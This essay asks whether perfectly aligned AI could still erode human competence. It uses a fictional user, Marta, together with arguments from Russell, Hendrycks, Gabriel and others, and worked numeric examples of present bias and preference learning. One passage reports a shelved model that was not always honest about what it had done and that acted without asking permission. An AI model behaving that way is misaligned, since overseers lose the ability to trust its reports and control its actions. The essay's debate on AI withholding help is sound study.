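# Whether enfeeblement threatens humanity even if AI is perfectly aligned

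## What enfeeblement and perfect alignment mean

Enfeeblement, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), is a population's loss of the skill, knowledge, judgment or will to act without AI. Most research on the dangers of AI deals with systems that pursue goals nobody wanted, or people who use capable systems to do harm. The question about enfeeblement is whether people would lose the ability to run their own lives and their civilization if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, and whether that loss would put humanity in danger.

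Suppose a woman named Marta gets an AI assistant at thirty. It plans her routes, drafts her letters and keeps her accounts. After a few years it also advises her on which job to take and which medical treatment to choose. It does all of this well, always at her request, and it never deceives her. At fifty she cannot find her way across the city she grew up in or tell whether her tax return is correct. When she faces a hard choice, she asks the assistant without first trying to weigh it up herself. But her finances are in better order than at thirty, and she has had thousands of free hours that her mother never had. Has anything gone wrong?

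If something has gone wrong, it is hard to say when, because the assistant never did anything in those twenty years that she would have complained about. Whether something has gone wrong depends on what she has lost and on what "always as asked" was supposed to guarantee.

### What people lose, and what they don't

Competence here means the ability to do a task, or to judge how well it was done, without AI help. The ability to judge matters because even an editor who could never write a novel can spot a bad one. Marta has lost both abilities when it comes to her taxes.

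Still, Marta's situation amounts to enfeeblement only when the skill declines everywhere, so that her neighbours and her accountant are in the same position. People have always relied on other people's skills. Hardly anyone who eats bread could grow the wheat, and this is fine because somebody can, and the rest can hire that person or learn from them.

Enfeeblement is a loss of ability, which is different from a loss of bargaining power. If an accountant's clients all switch to software because it costs less, he is still as good at accounting as he was last year, but he has lost his income and his leverage, because nobody minds any longer if he threatens to quit. Conversely, someone who inherits a large stake in an AI company may have enormous power and be unable to do anything unaided. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions by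 the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), lists "human enfeeblement" and "economic displacement of humans" as separate hazards.

Enfeeblement also differs from trusting an AI that makes mistakes. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a machine has relied on it too much, and a better machine would solve her problem. It would not solve Marta's and would probably make it worse, since the more dependable her assistant is, the less reason she has to practise or to check. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and puts the two problems in separate entries, one for "overreliance and unsafe use" and the other for a loss of agency that can include people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The entries don't match the distinction exactly. The overreliance entry also includes dependence that weakens autonomy, and the agency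 entry covers people who hand over important decisions whether or not they could still make them well.

A population can also end up without a skill in two ways. Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person once had, which is what happened to Marta. Non-acquisition is never learning the skill, as with her son, who has never planned a route or balanced an account because the assistant was there from the start. Marta remembers that she used to manage, and roughly what managing involved, so she might notice the loss and might be able to teach, whereas her son has nothing to compare himself with. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they use AI, but to detect non-acquisition they need a comparison group who learned without it. Over time, deskilling gives way to non-acquisition as the people who once had the skill die.

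### What "aligned" could mean

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* explains alignment as whether an AI system matches humans' intentions and values. This is a fair definition, though intentions and values are different. Marta intended to get her taxes filed, but she may also have valued understanding her own affairs.

The standard map of these differences comes from a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could align with:

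1. Instructions: it does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means by the instruction.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

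Perfect alignment is the assumption that an AI does exactly what the people it serves want, under a stated interpretation of "want". Whether such an AI could enfeeble anyone depends heavily on that interpretation.

An AI perfectly aligned in either of the first two senses, with our instructions or with our intentions, could plainly still enfeeble us. Gabriel objects that following instructions literally leads to the fate of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Marta's assistant didn't make that mistake, because it understood that "do my taxes" means lawfully and on time. But neither her instructions nor her intentions included staying able to do them herself, so an assistant that followed both had no reason to preserve that ability.

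Revealed preferences look even worse for Marta, because she chose the assistant every day for twenty years, about seven thousand times. Gabriel gives several reasons not to read too much into such a record. Any pattern of behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Marta may leave the accounts to the assistant because she hates them, or she may rather like them but be tired in the evenings. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they put a small convenience now ahead of a large benefit later. They adapt, and come to want only what they are used to. And behaviour is evidence only about situations that people actually meet, so we can't learn from Marta's ordinary days how much she would want to be able to navigate on the day the assistant stops working. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences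 are not enough for alignment, but also notes that developers still rely heavily on what users choose and click.

In this report, immediate preferences are what a person asks for or chooses now, including instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences. Reflective preferences are what a person would want after informed and unhurried thought, and they correspond closely to informed preferences. If alignment means following reflective preferences, the answer to the title question is no longer obvious, because it depends on what the person would want. If Marta, shown at thirty what she would be like at fifty, would have asked the assistant to leave her some of the work, then it was misaligned for twenty years, however happy she was with it. If she would have been glad to be rid of the accounts, then she endorses her dependence and the assistant was aligned. Gabriel points out, following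 Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harming ones. So a reflective assistant protects people's competence only to the extent that, on reflection, they want to keep it. Their reflective preferences include what they want about their own wants, such as wanting to want to practise.

By contrast, an assistant aligned with Marta's objective interests would treat her lost abilities as a harm, whatever she said about them. The accounts of well-being that Gabriel describes include education, autonomy and a sense of self-worth alongside health and security. The assistant might still decide that the benefits outweighed the harm.

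Alignment with values takes in other people, whom the other readings mostly leave out. Gabriel discusses these goals mainly for one person with one AI, but enfeeblement happens to a population. An AI that followed a society's moral principles could consider Marta's son, and people not yet born, who never asked for anything.

The definition of alignment risks settling the dispute by itself. If alignment means obeying instructions, it is almost trivially true that aligned AI can enfeeble people. It is trivially false if alignment means serving people's objective interests and competence always outranks convenience among those interests. Most of the real disagreement is about reflective preferences, where the answer depends on what people would in fact want and how a machine could find out.

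### How a machine could learn what people want

The best-known formal proposal for finding out what people want is the assistance game, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes in his essay *If We Succeed* (2022). In the simplest version, a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the human wants it. Only the human knows this function. The robot starts with a range of guesses about it, each with a probability, and updates them as it watches what the human does. The human knows that the robot is watching and can teach it by example, by making requests or by giving commands.

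Some invented numbers show how this would work with Marta. Suppose the assistant considers two possibilities equally likely: she just wants her letters written, or she wants to remain someone who can write them. It assumes that a person who just wants letters hands over the job 90% of the time, and that a person who wants to keep the skill does so 30% of the time. Each handover then multiplies the odds in favour of "just wants letters" by three:

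$$\text{odds after } n \text{ handovers} = 1 \times (0.9/0.3)^n$$

The assistant is 75% sure after one handover and more than 99% sure after five, at which point it has no reason to raise the matter again.

Suppose instead that the assistant knows people who want to keep a skill are often tired, and hand over the job 80% of the time anyway. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.125, and after five handovers the assistant is only about 64% sure, which leaves enough doubt to make asking worthwhile. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the assistant assumes about human weakness.

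Russell illustrates the general point with chess. If a player loses because she made a mistake, a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. He argues that the machine therefore has to account for how human minds work. Researchers have also extended the framework to people who do not know their own preferences, which is probably closer to Marta's situation.

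In an assistance game, a robot that is unsure what the human wants has no incentive, under the framework's assumptions, to stop the human from switching it off. Even when it knows nothing about the human's preferences, it will take what Russell calls "empowering" actions, which enlarge the set of things the human can do. These actions don't obviously protect against enfeeblement, because an option that a person can exercise only through the assistant is still an option. Marta can get far more done at fifty than she could at thirty, and her options have grown the whole time while her competence has shrunk.

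### For how long, and how bad

A definition of perfect alignment must also specify how long the alignment lasts. In one version of the thought experiment, the AI stays aligned for ever. In a weaker version, it is aligned when people hand a task over to it, but may not stay aligned afterwards. The difference matters because developers retrain and replace systems, owners change, and attackers break in.

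The choice matters because one obvious reason for people to stay competent is to guard against AI becoming misaligned. If alignment holds only at handover, people may later need to notice that something has changed and take the work back, and Marta could do neither. If alignment is guaranteed forever, her skills aren't needed for that purpose, and anyone who thinks they still matter has to give another reason. One reason may be that an AI with permanently perfect goals could still stop running, for example if it lost electricity.

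The word "threatens" in the title refers to existential catastrophe, an event that either wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, meaning the good futures it could have had. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. Enfeeblement could contribute to extinction if the machines stopped and people could no longer feed themselves. But many people who worry about enfeeblement have in mind the other kind of catastrophe, in which everyone is alive and comfortable but nobody can change where civilization is heading.

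For that to qualify, the loss has to be permanent. Even a society that forgot how to do most things for two centuries would not meet this condition if it then relearned them. The loss also has to be one of potential, and people disagree about what humanity's potential consists of. A well-cared-for population of Martas may have lost nothing if potential is a matter of how well lives go, but may have lost most of it, while feeling fine, if potential includes people governing themselves.

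Perfect alignment is a thought experiment, not a description of present systems. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. We assume perfect alignment to see whether solving alignment would be enough, and there are four main positions on that question.

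- AI that faithfully does what people want will still wear away their competence, because effort is tiring and help is always at hand.
- AI that served people's reflective preferences would prevent this, because people who thought it over would want to stay capable.
- AI that held back help in order to keep people capable would be overriding their choices for their own good, which is paternalism and therefore a kind of misalignment.
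- Losing competence does people no harm so long as AI goes on providing for them.

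## The case that aligned AI would still erode human capability

The claim that aligned AI would still enfeeble people doesn't depend on any machine going wrong. It depends on some ordinary facts about how people learn, and on machines capable enough for those facts to start to matter. As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Skills need practice. People who stop practising get worse, and people who never start never learn.
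2. People practise mostly because they have to.
3. Capable AI that does what people want removes the need.
4. Given an easy option and a laborious one, most people usually take the easy one.
5. So competence declines, first in individuals and then across the population.
6. Past some point, people can't rebuild it.

The decline follows from the four claims above it, allowing for some imprecision in the word "mostly". The claim that people couldn't rebuild what they had lost is the weakest of the six and doesn't follow from any of the others.

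Hardly anyone disputes that skills need practice. Measuring how fast AI help erodes particular skills takes experiments, and the everyday examples that writers give are not much use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that many people can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and cites a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents couldn't spell "separate". But the survey isn't evidence of decline without a figure from before spellcheckers, and people were misspelling "separate" long before then.

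Capable AI would, almost by definition, remove the need to practise. Russell imagines everyone having an organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal, able to design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach children to read. He estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. With that much to gain, nobody is likely to forgo AI in order to preserve human skills such as bookkeeping.

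Alignment also contributes to the erosion of human capability, since people have less reason to check an assistant they can depend on. Hendrycks describes a company whose human overseers at first review everything an AI produces. After months or years in which they find nothing to correct, the company drops the oversight because it takes time. He means this as a warning about AI that later turns out to be dangerous. If the AI were perfectly aligned, the company would be right to drop the oversight, but the overseers would still get out of practice.

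### Why people bother to learn

The premise that people practise mostly because they have to is more contentious, and Russell has done the most to defend it, in a 2020 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He starts from an estimate that people have spent about a trillion person-years throughout history learning to be competent human beings. If something like a hundred billion people have ever lived, that is ten years each. What they learned doesn't carry over by itself, so every child has to learn it from people who already know it.

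Russell says people went to the trouble of learning "because you have to", since otherwise things fall apart. Societies also reward learning for its own sake, with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes. He thinks they do this mostly because learning is useful, rather than because of the Enlightenment. Once learning stops being useful, he expects that this habit might decay very rapidly unless people take steps to prevent it.

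Wiblin objected that plenty of people learn things out of curiosity that are no use to them at work, and that AI could presumably make education far more entertaining. Russell replied that nobody can tell from how curious people are now how curious they would be in a different situation. Children who grow up among wolves, he said, don't write poetry or try to learn physics. In his view, scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture and isn't natural at all, so a society has to ask what kind of culture produces adults who keep their "curiosity and autonomy and vigor".

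The wolf children are poor evidence for this. A child alone in the woods has no language, no company and not enough to eat, and these matter far more than the lack of a reason to study. A child in a world run by aligned AI would have better teachers than anyone has ever had. Small children also explore everything within reach without anyone teaching them to. But the argument for enfeeblement needs only the weaker claim that people aren't born with the kind of curiosity that gets someone through ten years of medical training, and the example does support that.

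People also keep practising some skills they don't need. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still study chess openings, and people who own cars still run marathons. But people choose hobbies by taste, and their tastes don't match what a civilization needs. Gardening and cooking would probably survive any amount of automation, but it is harder to picture many people spending years learning to run a sewage works or audit a bank for pleasure.

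Some need for human skill might also remain. Russell told 80,000 Hours that people would keep an advantage in roles such as childcare and looking after the old, because they know first-hand what it is like to be a person. He thinks these jobs have low status mainly because nobody has invested in learning how to do them well, whereas an orthopaedic surgeon setting a broken leg draws on something like a trillion dollars of research. A society could develop that expertise over decades, but its people would still not understand technical systems such as the electricity supply.

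If culture produces curiosity and vigour, people can choose to maintain a culture that does so. Russell wouldn't deny this, since he calls for research and educational reform, though he admits that he has no solution to the enfeeblement problem. His claim about culture therefore shows that human competence isn't guaranteed once people no longer need it, but not that it will disappear.

### "Just a little more helpful"

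The idea that comfort might ruin people is much older than AI research. Russell traces his version to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a vast machine looks after everybody. Nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time giving and listening to remote lectures. More recent writers tend to cite the film *WALL-E*, where people too weak to walk rely on robots to bring them everything.

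Whoever built the machine in Forster's story presumably didn't think about what it would do to people. Near the end of his essay, Russell considers a case in which everybody has thought about it, and assumes that researchers have overcome all the technical obstacles to alignment. In his scenario, people say they don't want to become a race of lotus eaters, like the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat a fruit and lose interest in going home. The machines might respond by standing back so that people have to exert themselves. "But exertion is tiring", he writes, and people are short-sighted. They might therefore design AI systems that give a bit less weight to humanity's long-term vigour and are "just a little more helpful" than the machines would otherwise be, which he calls a very slippery slope.

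People could lose their capability through a series of small choices. Suppose that Marta's assistant leaves her an hour of work a day because she would want to stay capable. A rival company offers an assistant that leaves fifty minutes. The difference seems small, and she has had a long week, so she switches. The next version leaves forty. After six such changes she has no work left, though she never had to choose between an hour and nothing. The remaining work also gets harder as her skills decline, so each cut is more tempting than the last.

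Russell discusses this under the heading of misuse, next to a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety catch from an AI system to take over the world. The heading is accurate because the assistant at the bottom of the slope is not aligned with what Marta would want on reflection, and she chose it to replace one that was. If alignment means serving immediate preferences, Russell's argument shows how aligned AI erodes competence directly. If it means serving reflective preferences, his argument shows that people might not keep an aligned AI when a more obliging one is for sale. Anyone who stipulates that AI will always serve reflective preferences has ruled out the slope by assumption, and still has to explain what would stop people from building AI that serves immediate ones.

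### Competition, complexity and speed

Russell's argument relies on people being tired and short-sighted, but Hendrycks gives reasons to think that people of better character wouldn't do much better. Most of his paper is about AI systems that become selfish because the selfish ones spread fastest, which is a failure of alignment. But he also covers systems whose only objective is to be helpful.

Hendrycks starts from competition. Suppose a company has spent a year giving its AI detailed descriptions of the adverts it wants, and the adverts have done well. Someone notices that it would be more efficient to tell the AI to run a new campaign based on the successful ones. A manager who wants to keep her staff in practice can refuse, but then she pays for human work that her rivals no longer pay for. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that resist this trend to lose out to those that go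 along with it, so even people willing to do the work themselves would have to hand it over to AI.

He adds that AI systems may make the world more complicated, for instance because automated processes create new systems that somebody has to understand. He also argues that if everything changes faster, people have less time for each decision and must pass more of the important ones to AI. In either case, people could lose effective control "even though AIs would only be doing what we told them to do".

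Growing complexity can leave people incompetent even if nobody loses a skill. A tax accountant who has stayed in practice and is as good as she was twenty years ago can't check a return if the tax code has become ten times as long and AI wrote most of it for other AI to apply. This argument is stronger than the one from laziness, but it is also conditional, because Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives the growing complexity.

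Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describe enfeeblement as the sum of countless small decisions to delegate. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but each makes it a little harder to act independently, so people rely on AI more and lose their abilities faster. Eventually they may lose the ability to recognise when a recommendation is wrong for them. Organisations make this worse when they automate decisions, because a bank's customers or a hospital's patients lose the employees who used to exercise judgment on their behalf.

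Not all of this applies to perfectly aligned AI. Some of their examples, such as a person in a mental health crisis who gets harmful advice from a chatbot, involve misplaced trust, which better AI would fix. The spiral of delegation would remain, because it requires only that AI give good help and that people accept it.

### Whether people could get their skills back

Grey and Segerie say that enfeeblement reinforces itself after "critical thresholds", and that society may reach a point where reversing it is practically impossible even if everyone can see the danger. They don't say where the thresholds are, and it isn't obvious that any exist.

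One way to look for a threshold is to count the people who can still teach. Suppose that a million people know how to run a power grid without AI, and that each of them trains an average of *r* successors. After *g* generations the number who know how is

$$N = 1{,}000{,}000 \times r^g$$

If each expert trains one successor (*r* = 1), the number of experts never changes. If each trains half a successor on average, the number falls to one in about twenty generations, or five hundred years. At a tenth of a successor, it takes six generations, or a hundred and fifty years. If nobody trains anyone, the skill is lost when the people who have it now die. So a gradual decline in a common skill gives a society plenty of time to react. The dangerous case is a whole generation skipping the training because AI was there from the start.

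But a society can only react to what it notices. Critch and Krueger propose tracking measures that people can broadly agree on: attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They concede that most of the research they knew of on how the internet and other media affect people was observational, which made it hard to draw clear policies from. The list is also limited to general abilities, so a population could score well on every item and still contain nobody who can restart a power station.

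Even if people notice a problem, they may not act on it. Russell made this point about social media, telling 80,000 Hours that people had already seen its corrosive effects but had not fixed them.

Still, even a society that had lost its last expert would have books, recordings and, most importantly, the AI. Russell included teaching children to read in his list of things that general-purpose AI could do. An AI that can run a power grid and explain anything to anyone could presumably teach people to run one, and if it is aligned, it will do so when asked. The claim that people couldn't rebuild their competence is therefore the weakest premise. While aligned AI is still running, people who want their skills back can regain them with a lot of effort. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody wants to learn, or if the AI is gone and people can no longer rely on it to teach them or do the work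 for them.

### From weakness to catastrophe

Critch and Krueger class enfeeblement among "hazardous social conditions", which make disasters more likely but are not disasters themselves. Enfeeblement could lead to an existential catastrophe in three main ways, which depend on different assumptions about how long AI stays aligned and keeps working.

The most obvious route to catastrophe is that the systems people depend on fail and nobody can replace them. Forster's story ends this way, when the machine breaks down and no one understands it well enough to repair it. Critch and Krueger mention that once AI is embedded in something like food distribution, switching it off becomes politically impossible, so a society might be stuck with a system it knows is faulty. But a catastrophe would require a nearly worldwide failure that outlasted food stores, because regions with working systems could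 send help after a local failure.

Even then, some people would probably survive if anyone anywhere still farmed by hand. Grey and Segerie report an estimate that a permanent collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely. The odds of recovery would presumably be worse for people who had never grown anything. A guarantee of permanent reliability would rule out this route, but a guarantee of permanent alignment would not, since even an aligned machine can lose power.

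Enfeeblement could also lead people to mismanage other dangers. Critch and Krueger argue that if individuals and institutions get worse at making decisions, they will also get worse at handling the hazardous technologies they inherited from earlier generations, including AI. A society with poor judgment is more likely to release a powerful misaligned system because no one coordinated its development, or because no one recognised how powerful or misaligned it was. Such a system is also more likely to be released against its developers' will. If AI were guaranteed to stay aligned for ever, these risks would disappear, but those from other technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, would remain.

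Aligned AI would presumably help prevent other catastrophes, and Critch and Krueger themselves note that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that do so. People's bad judgment therefore matters only where they keep the final decision and the AI defers to it. If a cabinet could no longer follow a briefing on a dangerous virus and ordered a laboratory to keep working with it, an AI aligned with instructions would carry out the order. An AI aligned with reflective preferences would ask what the ministers would have ordered if they had understood the briefing, and would at least object. So even if AI were guaranteed to stay aligned, this risk would remain if alignment means obedience, but would mostly disappear if it means serving what people would want on reflection.

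On the last route, society keeps working and people are safe and comfortable, but their diminished condition becomes permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories of existential catastrophe include "permanent stagnation", where civilization never reaches technological maturity, and "flawed realization", where it does so in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. A world in which AI keeps doing excellent science for people who can't follow any of it would be a flawed realization, if it is a catastrophe at all. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a human race without purpose, in which most people have very little autonomy, knowledge or learning, would be a disaster, and he put it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

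This is the only one of the three routes that remains fully possible if AI stays aligned and reliable forever. But under those conditions the AI is always there to teach, so a lack of skill can't make enfeeblement permanent. For it to last, people would have to lose the desire to be capable and not regain it in any later generation. The case for catastrophe then rests on Russell's claim that curiosity and vigour are products of culture that can fade when nothing requires them, and on his judgment that comfortable people who had lost them would have lost something that matters.

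## The reply that AI serving reflective preferences would protect competence

Russell worries that comfortable people with no curiosity or vigour would have lost something that matters. If it would have mattered to those people themselves, an AI that understood what they wanted would not have let them lose it. Russell gives this reply himself. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he set out three principles for designing AI, the first being that a machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences. He said this already covers enfeeblement, because human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled".

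A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes decline to help. Russell's example was a machine that refuses to tie your shoelaces, just as parents eventually stop tying their child's laces and let the child figure it out. Wiblin saw something "interestingly patronizing" in the image. Russell agreed that the parent was the wrong metaphor, since people are not the machines' children and don't want to be. He said the right relationship had no precedent in nature or in any human society that he knew of. Many people would still call such a machine paternalistic, and Russell's answer has to be that it is doing what its user wants in the long run.

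As an argument, the reply is short:

1. A perfectly aligned AI does what people would want on reflection.
2. On reflection, people would not want to be enfeebled.
3. So a perfectly aligned AI would not enfeeble them.

A perfectly aligned AI serves people's reflective preferences by definition, so the reply depends on whether people would reject enfeeblement if they thought about it. If they would, enfeeblement is one of the ways alignment can fail, and it would not remain a danger once researchers had solved alignment.

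This requires a gap between what people do and what they prefer, and Russell told 80,000 Hours that such gaps exist. He said people don't prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for the next few centuries, but that "happens to be what we're doing". He thinks AI could help people notice the discrepancy and change their behaviour. But his example is a failure of collective decision-making, in which one driver who stays at home makes almost no difference. Marta could have written her own letters whenever she liked, so if she really preferred to, we need to explain why she didn't.

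### Wanting to want

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in a 1971 paper that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. His example is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. When he takes the drug, he satisfies one of his desires, but not the one he identifies with. Frankfurt thought that caring about which desires they act on makes someone a person.

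Marta's case is milder. At nine in the evening she wants the assistant to write to her sister, but she also wishes she wanted to write the letter herself. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, connects Frankfurt's idea to Russell's worry, arguing that good care helps people act on what they "want to want", not only on what they want.

Still, a second-order desire isn't automatically a reflective preference. Marta may wish she wanted to learn calligraphy only because a colleague she envies is good at it, and she might lose that wish after thinking about it for five minutes. An assistant that kept encouraging her to learn calligraphy would be acting on a passing wish about what to want, which she might not endorse on reflection.

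Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. Considering who people wish they were takes their second-order desires into account, and assuming they know more is supposed to filter out foolish desires. If these extrapolated people would all refuse to become helpless, the AI would leave humans things to do, even if every living person was asking it for more help.

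Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with people who look after others. He reads Forster's story as an example of bad care, because the machine meets people's needs while making them unable to look after themselves or one another. Good care, he argues, must also empower people "to no longer need care". His other example is *The Veldt*, a 1950 story by Ray Bradbury about a family whose house does everything for them. When the father announces that he will switch it off for a while, one of the children asks in horror whether they will have to tie their own shoes.

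Caregivers sometimes refuse requests, and Christian asks what could justify a machine in doing the same. He considers several grounds. A parent who stops a child from pushing something metal into a socket may be acting on the parent's own wishes, or on an objective idea of what is good for the child. Neither ground supports Russell's reply, which depends on the refusal coming from the preferences of the person refused. But the parent may also be acting for the grateful adult the child will become, or serving the "higher" of two goals the child already has. Both of these grounds fit Russell's reply well.

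The comparison with parents has a weakness, however. Parents stop tying their children's laces largely because they won't always be there to do it. That is the best reason for letting a child struggle, and it doesn't apply to a machine that stays aligned and never breaks down. Christian accepts that care for the dying can't aim at independence as care for children does. It isn't obvious which kind of care is the better model for Marta's bookkeeping.

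### Whether preferences are the right target

So far the reply has depended on the assumptions that Marta has reflective preferences and that an AI should serve them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. A preference is only a ranking of options, which people construct from their values and reasons. Suppose Marta would rather write to her sister herself because she thinks family letters should come from the person who signs them. From that reason, an assistant can infer that she'd also want to write the condolence card to her uncle but not the complaint to the gas company, which it couldn't infer from the ranking alone.

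They call serving informed preferences a "partial solution". It works when people's preferences change because they have learned something, since an AI can then aim at what they would want once they knew it. It works less well when their preferences drift, or when they take up a new way of life or come to accept whatever is available, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. It is especially hard to apply to preferences that AI itself has changed.

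Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. Their sketch of those standards gives some support to both sides of the enfeeblement question. A good assistant puts a person's values ahead of their immediate requests, which favours leaving Marta some of the work. But when a choice is hard, it also doesn't pretend to know which option is better or try to optimise the person's life. I doubt such an assistant would refuse to tie anyone's shoelaces, and it would more likely ask Marta whether she wanted to learn.

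Rousse raises a different problem, that people may not have ready-made values for an AI to find. On his account, people form values by caring about things, and caring takes skills that need practice. These include turning a vague sense that "something is off" into words that other people can act on, and committing to a project without knowing how it will turn out. If the assistant drafts all of Marta's arguments and always recommends the best option, she gets less practice at both.

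If Rousse is right, an AI that relies on people's reflection has a reason to keep them able to reflect, even if it lets all their other skills decline. But his argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements. Yudkowsky's proposal would avoid the problem by having the AI do the reflecting, which Rousse would presumably strongly object to.

### A worked example

The most common reason for someone to want to practise and not do it is present bias, the extra weight that people give to costs and benefits that fall now. Suppose that an evening of practice costs Marta 2 units of effort and brings her 3 units of benefit later. At the moment of choice, anything later counts half. On the evening itself, practice is worth

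$$-2 + 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$$

so she delegates. If she decides today about an evening next month, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so both count half:

$$0.5 \times (-2 + 3) = +0.5$$

Suppose now that she wants to practise. She could spend years planning to do so and then handing the work over each evening. An assistant that served her immediate preferences would take the work every time, while one that served her reflective preferences would help her stick to the plan. The reply is most convincing here, because the assistant isn't imposing anyone else's idea of a good life on her.

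But the example leaves out what AI does to the benefit. Much of what Marta gained from practice was that she could catch mistakes and could manage when nobody was around to help. A reliable assistant makes both less valuable. Suppose it cuts the later benefit from 3 to 1.5. Practice planned in advance is then worth

$$0.5 \times (-2 + 1.5) = -0.25$$

so even the calm and well-informed Marta would rather delegate. She has no present bias left to correct, and an assistant that took over the work would be serving her reflective preferences perfectly.

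| Later benefit of practice | Value on the evening | Value planned in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | She practises without prompting |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | She plans to practise but delegates |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | She delegates and is content to |

With these numbers, an AI that serves her reflective preferences changes what she does only when the later benefit is between 2 and 4. Above 4, she practises anyway, because even half the benefit exceeds the effort. Below 2, practice isn't worth the effort even on reflection. Other numbers would change the range, but any amount of present bias produces one, and a more dependable assistant lowers the benefit of practice, so more skills fall below the range. Such an AI would therefore protect only the skills that people still think are worth practising on reflection, and there will be fewer of these as AI gets better.

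Several things could bring a skill back into the band. Marta may value understanding her own affairs for its own sake. If that is worth 1 unit to her, the benefit rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and she keeps her plan to practise. She might also want insurance against the assistant failing. If there is a 1% chance that it will fail one day, and the skill would then be worth 100 units to her, that adds about another unit. But the insurance is worth nothing if the assistant is guaranteed never to fail.

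An aligned AI could also make practice less of a chore. If lessons were as entertaining as Wiblin imagines and halved the burden of practice to 1, planning to practise would be worthwhile again even with a benefit of 1.5 (0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = +0.25). This seems to me a better model for an aligned assistant than the machine that won't tie your laces. Better lessons wouldn't preserve every skill, because some are dull no matter how good the teaching is.

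### Learning a preference from behaviour that contradicts it

An assistant that serves reflective preferences has to find out what they are, and the most obvious evidence, a person's everyday choices, is misleading here. If Marta delegates on 95 evenings out of 100, it is unclear how the assistant could learn that, on reflection, she would rather practise.

Many systems that learn preferences assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose what they prefer and sometimes slip. The standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, gives the odds of her choosing practice as

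$$\frac{P(\text{practise})}{P(\text{delegate})} = e^{k(U_{\text{practise}} - U_{\text{delegate}})}$$

where *U* is how much she values each option and *k* is a positive number that is larger the more consistently she chooses what she values. Marta's odds are 5 to 95. No positive *k* can produce odds below one unless delegating has the higher value, so the assistant must conclude that she prefers to delegate. The assumption behind the formula is that mistakes are random. Present bias isn't random, because it pushes her the same way every evening.

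Knowing about tiredness kept the assistant unsure about Marta's letters, and programmers could tell it about present bias too. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that its conclusions would then be only as good as its list of human weaknesses. The assistant could instead try to learn Marta's biases and preferences together. Against this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate sensible explanations from absurd ones that fit equally well, and that favouring simpler explanations doesn't fix this. For example, Marta's record is consistent with her trying to get as little of what she wants as possible.

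Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A machine with this assumption can treat some choices as the result of haste or habit, and give more weight to decisions a person has thought about for longer. A plan that Marta made over a quiet weekend would count for more than a handover at the end of a long Tuesday. This is a sensible fix, but it may give too much weight to plans. People who sign up for evening classes in January tend to forget how tired they will be in March, so their choices in March can reflect something they overlooked when planning.

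The assistant can also ask people what they want. Russell noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that airline booking systems already ask whether people prefer an aisle or a window seat. He also thinks machines could learn what people in general want from books, including novels. His essay counts even social structures as evidence about preferences, and societies spend a lot on schools, which might suggest that people want to be competent. But by Russell's own account, people built schools mostly because they needed the skills. A machine studying schools couldn't easily tell whether people wanted competence for itself or only for what it got them, and that difference would matter in a world where AI provides those things.

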